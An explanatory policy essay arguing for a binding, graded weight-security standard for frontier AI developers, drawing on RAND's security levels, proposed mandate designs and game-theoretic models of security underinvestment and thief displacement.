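# The case for a single weight security standard binding all frontier AI developers

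## Model weights, security levels and what a single binding standard would mean

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns during training, which determine what it does. The largest language models, which power chatbots and AI agents, have weight files that take up terabytes. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, mostly keep these files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Anyone who copied the files could run the model without going through the company.

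For that reason, a number of researchers, advocacy groups and AI companies want all frontier developers to meet a common standard for guarding their weights, and some want it to be legally binding. They argue that thieves can choose their target, so strong security at one company does little for the public if a rival keeps an equally capable model behind weaker defences. They add that a company that is alone in paying for strong security bears a cost that its rivals avoid.

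### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of that spending without having to train the model. To run the stolen copy, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training begins. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and an attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

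RAND had practical reasons for concentrating on weights rather than AI companies' other secrets. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial vendors. Weight files are large, and few tasks require anyone to read a whole file, so a company can route all use through software that resists copying and can monitor for large transfers. It cannot simply keep the files offline, because customers expect the model to be available online.

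Most of the developer's safeguards also don't apply to a stolen copy. When a customer uses a model through the company's service, the company can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those controls run on the company's servers, outside the model. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users of these models can trivially disable external safeguards and alter the model as they like.

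Theft may be worse than deliberate publication in one respect, because a developer that never planned to release its weights may not have taken precautions such as removing hazardous material from the training data and testing how the model behaves after hostile retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could bring the risks of open-weight models without any of the mitigations, and that the people holding them would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate company.

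### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND is an American non-profit research organisation whose scale Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since used for their own security goals. Its researchers and a co-author from the security firm now called Irregular interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. The team began by sorting attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

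The RAND researchers then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They included most of these because they found evidence of their use in real attacks, but relied on the experts' judgement for a few newer or more secretive methods. Many of the 38 are familiar to any company, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords or a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine. Others have little to do with hacking, such as bribery, extortion, placing an accomplice as a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment and armed break-in. Some of the tools are cheap, and RAND pointed to a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

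The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker to use against an average technology company with basic defences. By these scores, eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. RAND used the scores and further rounds of consultation to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker.

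| Level | Attacker the level should stop | RAND's examples | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access |
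| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | Hardware that protects weights while in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

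Each level has a definition and a benchmark, and the difference matters for any law based on them. The definition specifies the attacker to protect against, and the benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for doing so. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, so developers have some way to go before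 whether SL5 is attainable becomes a practical question.

A company cannot make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. Many of the 38 attack vectors are independent routes to the same weights, so excellent network security does little good if an employee with full access will take a bribe. A regulator that adopted only the convenient parts of a benchmark would leave some of those routes open.

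RAND built a shared scale because general cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, and without a common calibration, organisations can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. RAND thought this reasonable where a firm answers mainly for its own economic well-being, but a problem where the firm's security has broad consequences for society. This reasoning leads towards the argument for regulation, but RAND did not propose a law. It said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that the levels do not settle how much security any given model requires.

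### What "single" could mean

People who call for one standard may have different rules in mind. Suppose companies A and B each train a model that could substitute for a scarce weapons expert, while company C trains a weaker model that the law still covers.

Under a common protection target, all three companies must be able to stop the same attacker, such as a cybercrime syndicate, by whatever means they choose. Under a common control list, all three must install the same measures, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. Under a graded scale, A and B must meet the same high level of protection because their models are equally dangerous, while C must meet a lower one. The same rule converts capability into a required level for all three, and it can define each level as a target, a list of controls or a mixture of both.

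If legislators set a flat rule with A and B in mind, C pays for protection that its model does not need, but a rule lenient enough for C leaves the two dangerous models exposed. The graded scale avoids this problem, but it requires someone to measure how capable each model is.

The main advocates defend the graded scale. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks. It described each recommendation as the minimum the whole frontier field should apply. Version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* explains that certain mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection.

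Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise pairs capability thresholds with recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. They rise to security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons of that kind, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic would set the level of defence according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible common regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so on this view the protection a standard must demand depends partly on who has joined it.

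Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists SL4 among the measures that the company changed from its own commitments into recommendations for all developers, reasoning that some of them make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, while trying to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens. That could take the form of national regulation, but the company also accepts voluntary review by independent bodies in the shorter run. Anthropic therefore supports a common standard more firmly than a legal mandate.

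Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants legislation under which the federal government would hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards (ARI, 2026). The proposal extends to safety practices well beyond weight security.

Developers can agree on a graded scale of security levels and still disagree about which level a model needs. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 revision, reports that models posing misuse risks now call for "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the most serious misuse. The two companies define their capability thresholds differently, so these levels are not directly comparable, but a binding standard would need one authority to decide which security level each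 capability requires.

### Choices any standard must make

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for a mandate in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study. They offer the design, called SAFE-AI, as one of four illustrative approaches and do not endorse it over the others. SAFE-AI shows what legislators would have to decide.

A binding standard would need to define which developers it covers and what moves a developer from one level to the next. SAFE-AI uses training compute for both. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer must meet a baseline list of controls, set at about SL3, and performance goals, set at about SL3 to SL4, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, only the baseline applies, with yearly audits. Below 10²³, the developer registers its models and certifies its own compliance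 with the baseline. Read literally, this would require something like SL3 from a very small developer, which seems to conflict with the study's principle that burdens should be proportionate to risk.

Computation is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for capability. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ in capability, so tiers based on computation only approximately give equally capable models equal protection. Anthropic's thresholds track the danger more closely but are harder to apply. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

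Someone must also check that developers comply. Under SAFE-AI, a regulator in the US Department of Commerce would inspect premises, interview staff and receive reports of significant incidents within 72 hours. Government specialists could try to break into the most powerful developers' systems, and employees could report violations in confidence. Auditors may not yet be ready to do this work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs, and protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments and, as they disclose, could profit if governments adopt the recommendations.

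Finally, a binding rule needs enforcement. SAFE-AI starts with a corrective plan that allows, for example, 30 days to repair a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. A developer that does not comply faces fines. These start at $100,000 for lapses such as late incident reports and at $10 million for systemic failures, plus daily penalties until the developer fixes the problem. A cap, for instance 2% of annual revenue, limits the total. In the worst or most persistent cases, the regulator could publish the violation and halt the training or deployment of frontier models. A halt would probably hurt a company racing its competitors more than a capped fine would.

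### The argument in five premises

The case for a single binding standard rests on five claims:

1. Theft of frontier weights does serious external harm, meaning damage to people other than the company robbed.
2. Thieves can substitute one developer's model for another's.
3. Companies left alone protect their weights too little.
4. Voluntary agreement does not cure this.
5. A mandate's gains exceed its costs.

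Mitch and colleagues argue, by analogy with the chemical and nuclear industries, that the public would bear most of the harm from stolen weights. If so, a company's own interest may not be enough motive to prevent theft. The claim is still a forecast, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Support for premise 1 therefore comes from what the models can do, not from a record of damage.

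The reason to hold every developer to a single standard is that a thief may be able to use one company's model in place of another's. Where several models would serve equally well, the least-protected one determines the risk. If a thief needed one particular company's model, it would make sense to guard that model, and other companies' security would hardly matter. But substitution can also undercut the proposal, because a criminal who can manage with an open-weight model can download one for free instead of stealing. The Singapore Consensus puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the private frontier.

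Premises 3 and 4 explain why the standard should be binding. Developers have reasons to protect valuable property, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that the leading ones have money, expertise and published security commitments. Premise 3 requires only that these private reasons lead to less protection than the public harm would justify. Mitch and colleagues suspect this is the case, because a company in a race may treat security as an expense that slows it down, and may spend even less if it believes its rivals are neglecting security.

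A voluntary pact could in principle solve that problem. Anthropic has adopted commitments that take effect when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations, which is roughly how a pact would have to work. But it is difficult to be confident of that without an inspector. Mitch and colleagues rate the security that each option would achieve as low for self-regulation, medium-low for an industry-run certificate and high for a government mandate. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and the experience of other regulated industries, since nobody has tried the options on AI developers.

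The same paper rates the mandate worst for the burden on industry. It warns that strict rules could favour large firms over small ones, slow innovation and give an advantage to foreign competitors not bound by them. It concludes that the choice depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI could become, a question on which past accidents offer little guidance. The choice also depends on the security level required. RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next, so a mandate could be justified at SL3 but not at SL5. Premise 5 therefore can't be assessed until someone specifies the level and the models to which it applies.

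## Economic models in which the least-protected developer sets the risk

Older economic models of how groups protect themselves bear on two premises of the argument for a mandate: premise 2, that thieves can substitute one developer's model for another's, and premise 3, that companies left alone protect their weights too little. Some of these models predict that members of a group will spend too little on security, while others predict too much. Which prediction fits AI developers depends on how thieves choose their targets and who bears the loss.

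### When protection depends on the least effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which individual efforts can combine to protect a group. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with a walled city. If everyone works on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, the city's safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the city's safety depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

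Varian writes the expected payoff to participant i, in a group of two, as

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is participant i's effort, cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, and vᵢ is what the participant gains if the system holds. F combines the two efforts. It is x₁ + x₂ for total effort, the smaller of the two for the weakest link, and the larger for the best shot. P is the probability that the system holds. It rises with F, but each extra unit of F adds less than the one before.

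A participant stops adding effort when another unit would cost more than it is worth to that participant, which happens where P′, the probability added by one more unit, equals cᵢ/vᵢ. Under total effort or best shot, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others ride free. Free riding fails under the weakest-link rule because the group gets only as much protection as its lowest-effort member provides. Nobody gains by exceeding that effort, so the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone.

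Suppose each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). A participant then stops when the remaining chance of failure equals c/v, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a working system to that participant. If effort costs both participants 1 per unit, and a working system is worth 10 to the first and 2.5 to the second, the first would tolerate a 10% chance of failure and the second 40%. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance of failure is therefore 40%. If the two chose a level together, they would set P′ equal to (c₁ + c₂)/(v₁ + v₂), which leaves a 16% chance.

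That gap exists only because the participants differ. Varian shows that when they are identical, the level they reach separately is also the best level for the group, whatever its size. A weakest-link problem alone is therefore not a reason to regulate. But when the cost of effort differs between participants, adding more of them tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. On this reasoning, each new company at the AI frontier tends to lower the expected minimum level of security.

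Another difficulty with the weakest-link game is that any common level of effort, from zero up to the one just described, is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Hirshleifer thought people would reasonably settle on the best of these, and Varian confirms that they do if they choose in turn and can see one another's choices. Harrison and Hirshleifer ran experiments of that kind (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989) and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. In a pilot study by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (*Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, 2008), however, participants experimented with their choices and rarely converged.

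AI developers don't know one another's security costs, which makes good coordination harder. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient when each participant knows only its own cost.

A legal standard can help by letting each participant know what level of care to expect from the others. Varian considers a rule under which a participant who takes less than a set level of care must pay the other's losses if the system fails. If the court sets that level at the group's optimum, meeting it becomes an equilibrium. Strict liability, under which a participant pays regardless of the care it took, generally does not produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. This is an economic reason to define a minimum level of security, although a court could enforce it after an accident,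 without prior inspections.

### Interdependent security and tipping

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study participants who can protect themselves only against part of the risk, because the rest comes from others. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. If an airline does not screen, there is a chance p that it loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance q that it passes on a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane. Screening costs c and removes the danger from an airline's own check-in desks, but not from bags that the other airline transfers. An explosion costs the airline that suffers it L, and each airline starts with income Y. One airline's expected outcomes are:

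| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Screens** | Y − c | Y − c − qL |
| **Does not screen** | Y − pL | Y − pL − (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because a plane can be destroyed only once. For the same reason, screening is worth less to an airline when the other airline does not screen, since a plane saved from one bomb may be lost to another. An airline will screen if c is below pL when the other airline screens, but only if c is below pL(1 − q) when the other does not.

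Kunreuther and Heal set p at 0.2, q at 0.1, L at 1,000 and c at 185. The two thresholds are then 200 and 180, so each airline screens if it expects the other to, and neither screens if it expects the other not to. Both outcomes are stable, but each airline's expected cost is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does. A rule that forced both to screen would benefit both. By their formula, a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would have the same result.

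The problem is worse where one failure can spread to everyone. If a virus on one unprotected computer can infect a whole network, each owner's incentive to protect a machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. By contrast, a bomb can destroy only one plane, so airlines keep some incentive to screen even when the group is very large.

In a sequel, *You Only Die Once* (2003), Heal and Kunreuther allow firms to differ and find that one firm can sometimes tip all the rest into investing in security. In their three-airline example, security costs two of the airlines 85 each. It is worth only 71.25 to each of them while the third is unprotected, so they don't invest. If the third airline invests, the value rises to 90 and the other two follow. In networks where an unprotected firm is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group that can tip all the rest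 consists of the firms that impose the most risk on others.

Tipping raises a problem for the case for a universal mandate, because if one or two developers could tip the industry, a government might only need to persuade or subsidise those. But even when all its rivals are secure, a firm will invest only if security costs less than its own expected loss (c < pL in the airline model). AI developers are most likely to fall short of this condition at the highest security levels, where security costs the most.

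### What theft from one lab does to the others

None of these economic models describes AI developers exactly. Breaking into lab B does not give a thief access to lab A's files unless the labs share a supplier or some other weak point. But if the labs' AI models are about equally capable, the theft of B's model reduces the public benefit of protecting A's.

The weakest-link rule therefore applies to the public's safety more than to each lab's property. In Varian's game, a participant has no reason to do more than the least careful member, but a real lab does, because it gains from keeping its own weights even if a rival loses an equivalent model. Lab A's payoff is closer to P(x) · v − c · x, where x is A's own effort. A may protect itself well while B, which has less to lose or finds security more expensive, does not. Neither lab counts the harm to outsiders when it decides how much effort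 to put into security.

Suppose, as before, that lab A values the protection of its weights at 10, lab B values it at 2.5, and effort costs 1 per unit. Left alone, A accepts a 10% chance of theft and B a 40% chance. If a theft from either lab would also cost the public 87.5, both labs should keep the chance down to 2% once everyone's losses are counted. Varian's reassuring result for identical participants no longer holds either, because two identical labs would both ignore the public's loss.

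### An illustrative example with three labs

Suppose labs A, B and C hold near-equal models. In a given year, the chance of theft is 5% at A, 5% at B and 40% at C. These figures are invented. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) ≈ 46%

If developers A and B each cut their risk from 5% to 1%, the total falls only to 41%. If C instead cuts its risk from 40% to 5%, the total falls to 14%. However much A and B spend, the total cannot fall below 40% unless C reduces its own risk.

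C's weakness also reduces the public benefit of A's spending. While C remains at 40%, a cut from 5% to 1% at A alone lowers the total by about 2.3 percentage points. With C at 5%, the same cut lowers it by about 3.6 points. This difference gives the better-protected labs a reason to want a common rule.

The assumption of independence matters less than it may seem. If every thief who robbed A or B also robbed C in the same year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 40%, the same as for C alone. If no two labs were ever robbed in the same year, it would be 50%. C accounts for most of the risk in either case.

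Real thieves choose their targets rather than striking labs at random. Suppose one thief will make a single attempt, knows how well each lab is protected, and would succeed 5% of the time at A or B and 40% of the time at C. The thief goes to C, so the public's risk is 40% whether the chance of success at A and B is 5% or 1%. This is the weakest-link result in its pure form. C can reduce the public's risk to 5% by cutting the thief's chance of success there to 5%, but if C spends more, the thief will go to A or B instead and the risk will stay at 5%.

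The result fails when C's model is a poor substitute. If C's model is a year behind and the thief needs a current one, only A's and B's security affects the risk. The table compares the three cases, assuming in the first and last that thefts are independent.

| Security at the three labs | Near-equal models, independent thefts: chance of at least one | Near-equal models, one thief choosing the easiest lab: chance of success | C a year behind, independent thefts: chance of losing a current model |
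|---|---|---|---|
| A 5%, B 5%, C 40% | 46% | 40% | 10% |
| A and B cut to 1% | 41% | 40% | 2% |
| C cut to 5% | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| All three cut to 1% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Most thieves probably fall between these extremes. Let r be the value of C's older model to the thief, as a fraction of the value of a current one. A thief who weighs the chance of success against the prize will choose C if 0.40 × r is greater than 0.05, that is, if the older model is worth more than an eighth as much as a current one. A large gap in security can therefore outweigh a large gap in capability. But if C reduces the thief's chance of success to 10%, while A and B stay at 5%, the thief will prefer C only if its model is worth more than half as much as a current one.

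The value of r will differ between thieves. A criminal who wants help writing fraudulent messages may find last year's model almost as good as the newest, while a government trying to catch up with the frontier may have little use for it. How far apart real models are, and whether thieves have alternatives to stealing, are empirical questions.

A model can also fall behind the frontier without becoming safe. If it could stand in for a scarce weapons expert last year, it still can. This favours a coverage threshold based on what a model can do rather than on its rank among current models. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models at any time would release C from its duties while its weights were still dangerous.

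### When labs have reason to overspend

The possibility of diverting a thief to another lab affects how much each lab has reason to spend on security, as well as the public's risk. If most of the loss from a theft falls on the lab that is robbed, every lab gains by looking slightly harder to rob than its neighbour. Labs can then spend heavily to outdo each other without reducing the number of victims.

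Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, model this as a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker hits only the participants with the lowest protection. Player i starts with money M, loses L if robbed, and faces an attack with probability p. The player can buy protection eᵢ at a unit cost of b, and can buy self-insurance sᵢ, such as backups that reduce the damage, at a unit cost of c. The payoff is

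M − pL(1 − sᵢ) − b · eᵢ − c · sᵢ

for a player with the lowest protection, and M − b · eᵢ − c · sᵢ for everyone else. For almost all values of these quantities, players spend more on protection than would be best for the group.

*Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2011) proves that such a game has no stable outcome in which each player picks one level of protection and keeps to it. If all spend the same positive amount, any one of them would do better to spend nothing and accept the attack. If one spends more than another, it can cut back slightly and still be safe. If none spends anything, any one of them can escape the attack by spending a tiny amount.

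The cheapest arrangement for the group as a whole is a "sacrificial lamb". The players leave the member with the least to lose as the easiest target, and everyone else spends just enough to be better protected than that member. This is nearly the opposite of a common minimum standard, and it makes sense only because the model includes no losses beyond the victims' own. If the easiest target were a lab holding a dangerous model, the other labs would save money, but the thief would gain a capability that could harm everyone.

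Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their simplest model, each defender guards one target of equal value and chooses the probability of protecting it, and the attacker picks the target with the lowest probability. When the game has an equilibrium, every defender protects its target with certainty, which is generally far more protection than is best for the group. But they also find that defenders may spend too much or too little when damage can spread between targets, because each defender's security reduces the danger of contagion to others but also pushes attackers towards them.

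*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models AI and cybersecurity spending, reviews earlier work in which contagion makes private spending too low and targeting can reverse that result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) still uses Kunreuther and Heal's mechanism to derive the result that financial firms underinvest. A general claim that companies underinvest in security therefore depends on whether the harm comes from contagion or targeting.

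### Visible and hidden precautions

Whether a lab's security diverts thieves to other labs depends partly on whether they can see it. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares iron bars on a window with a safe hidden inside the house. Burglars can see the bars and may go to the neighbours instead, which he calls the diversion effect. Both bars and a safe reduce what a burglar can take once he has chosen the house. If every household adds the same precaution, burglary also becomes less profitable and less common, which he calls the deterrence effect. A single household ignores that effect because its own choice hardly changes how many people become burglars.

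Households acting alone therefore buy fewer hidden safes than they would agree to buy together. They buy too many visible bars if the diversion effect is larger than the deterrence effect, and too few if it is smaller.

Car theft provides evidence of both. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, and thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that auto theft fell substantially where Lojack became available, and that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

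In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to particular models in particular states and advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55%, but that thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The increase was especially strong for the models that Ford sold with Lojack elsewhere. Thieves moved to the closest unprotected substitute, and proponents of a single standard expect people trying to steal model weights to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because many car thieves steal often, while few groups could take a frontier model and each may try only a handful of times.

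AI security has both visible and hidden parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers publicly commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A thief can learn something from that difference, but internal monitoring and decoy files are harder to observe from outside. By Shavell's reasoning, labs have the least private incentive to adopt hidden measures, so a common requirement is most likely to add something there. An inspector would have to verify these measures in confidence, because publishing the details would make them visible.

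### Private loss and external harm

Shavell's test of what is best for society does not apply to model weights. He treats stolen goods as a transfer from victim to thief and counts only the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort as waste. When someone steals weights, the victim still has its copy and the thief has another. The main harm to society comes from what the thief then does with the model.

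His comparison can be adapted to include that cost. Suppose another unit of security costs a lab 1. If only that lab buys it, its chance of theft falls by *a*. If every lab buys it, each lab's chance of theft falls by *b*. Because *a* includes thieves diverted to rivals, it may be larger than *b*. Let *V* be the loss to the robbed lab and *D* the harm to everyone else, and suppose thefts are rare enough to ignore the chance of two in one year.

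A lab will keep buying security as long as a × V is greater than 1. For society, it is worth having every lab buy more as long as b × (V + D) is greater than 1. Labs left alone therefore stop too early if

D/V > a/b − 1

If D is zero and a is larger than b, labs overspend, and a mandate to spend more would add to the waste. If a unit of security reduces a lab's risk three times as much when that lab alone buys it as when every lab does, labs spend too little only if D is more than twice V. If D is large enough, they spend too little however strong the diversion effect is. Spending that labs see as an expensive contest might then buy roughly the amount of security the public needs.

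The case for a mandate thus depends on external harm, and the ratio of D to V probably varies with the thief. A commercial rival that steals a model and sells access to it could take a lot of business from the victim, but might do less harm to the public if it keeps the weights secret and runs the model with safeguards. A group that wants a weapon may never compete with the victim for customers, so the lab's loss would be small compared with the public's. Labs therefore have strong reasons of their own to guard against commercial rivals, but much weaker ones to guard against such groups.

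These motives overlap in practice because many defences against industrial spies also stop other thieves, so a lab that fears its competitors may protect the public without meaning to. The shortfall in security should be greatest for measures needed only against the most capable attackers, and at labs whose models are dangerous but bring in little revenue.

### Applying the models to real labs

The formulas show what must be true for a mandate to help, but researchers have not measured the main quantities. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a weight theft because there is no public record of past thefts, and D is a forecast. V is easier to judge, but a lab has reasons to keep its own estimate private. Changing lab C's invented 40% to 10% would reduce the total risk from 46% to about 19%, and C would no longer dominate it.

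All the models also simplify security. Varian treats a participant's protection as one number, and Kunreuther and Heal treat it as a yes-or-no choice. A real lab's protection has no single level, because a thief can choose among the attack vectors RAND identified. Lab A might have the best network defences but the worst screening of new employees. It would then be the hardest target for a hacker but the weakest link for a thief who plans to place an accomplice on its staff. A common standard could therefore require improvements from every lab, including those with the best overall reputation.

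Diversion happens only if a thief who attacks one lab leaves another alone. A state with several hacking teams could attack all the frontier developers at once, and one lab's better security would not then endanger its rivals. Treating the thefts as independent fits such an attacker better than assuming a thief who picks one target. Every lab's security would affect the total risk, although the least secure lab would still contribute most of it.

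An attacker may also respond to better security by trying harder. Varian adds a simple contest in which the defender's success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender's cost per unit of effort, relative to its stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. If it is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. A lab that counts only its own losses has a smaller stake than the public, so a determined government could keep attacking it in a situation where a defender acting for the public would deter the attack.

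Finally, the models treat the cost of security, c, as given. For a company in a race, that cost includes customers and research time lost to rivals that do less, so c depends partly on what competitors choose. A rule that binds every developer could lower c by removing this disadvantage, even if equipment and staff cost as much as before.

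## Competition and the record of voluntary security commitments

A company that slows down to protect its weights may fall behind a rival that does not. Premise 3 of the argument for a mandate (companies left alone protect their weights too little) and premise 4 (voluntary agreement does not fix this) both rest largely on that possibility. Game theory shows when competition would make a voluntary agreement fail and when a credible promise would be enough. The safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023 give some evidence of which situation the companies are in.

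### A model of an AI race

The best-known formal model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing.

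When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is therefore worth less than s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower gains by undercutting the leader's safety level if s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.4.

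More teams and more enmity between them tend to increase the danger. Knowing one another's capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows how far behind it is can tell how much risk it must take to win. Knowing about one another's precautions, however, can reduce the danger.

If s stands for precautions against theft, the model probably understates the problem in two ways. Its teams suffer the disaster themselves, but much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on outsiders. It also treats only the winner's safety as relevant, though a thief could steal from the team that came second. On the other hand, real developers compete over many years and many AI models, so they can respond to one another's conduct, and a developer whose weights were stolen would lose a valuable asset.

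### When assurance is enough

Suppose two labs each decide whether to pay for strong security. Each cell in the table shows lab A's payoff first and lab B's second. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| | B secures its weights | B stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures its weights** | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| **A stays lax** | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each lab does better by staying lax, whatever the other does. Against a secure rival it gets 9 instead of 8, and against a lax rival 6 instead of 4. Both therefore stay lax and get 6, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both were secure. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its word, but a large enough penalty for staying lax does. With a penalty slightly above 1, a lab will match a secure rival, and with a penalty above 2, it will secure its weights whatever the rival does.

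Now change the 9 to 7, so that a lax lab gains less from a rival's caution. A lab that expects its rival to be secure now prefers to be secure too, since 8 is more than 7. A lab that expects its rival to be lax still prefers to stay lax. Both outcomes are stable, as they were for Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, and the labs can reach the better one without any penalty if each is confident enough about the other. If p is the probability that the rival is secure, a lab should secure its weights when

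8p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 6(1 − p)

that is, when p is greater than two-thirds.

That level of confidence is harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose a lab has five rivals and a single lax one is enough to spoil the arrangement. If each rival is independently 90% likely to be secure, the chance that all five are secure is only 59%. A trusted inspector could raise the lab's confidence above two-thirds, even without the power to fine anyone.

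*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make such cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a quantity in this example. Companies trust one another more (a higher p), gain more from cooperating (a higher 8), lose less if a rival fails to cooperate (a higher 4), gain less by exploiting a cautious rival (a lower 9) or suffer more if everyone is careless (a lower 6). A legal penalty mainly lowers the 9 and the 6. Joint research, outside oversight and customers who insist on good security can raise the others.

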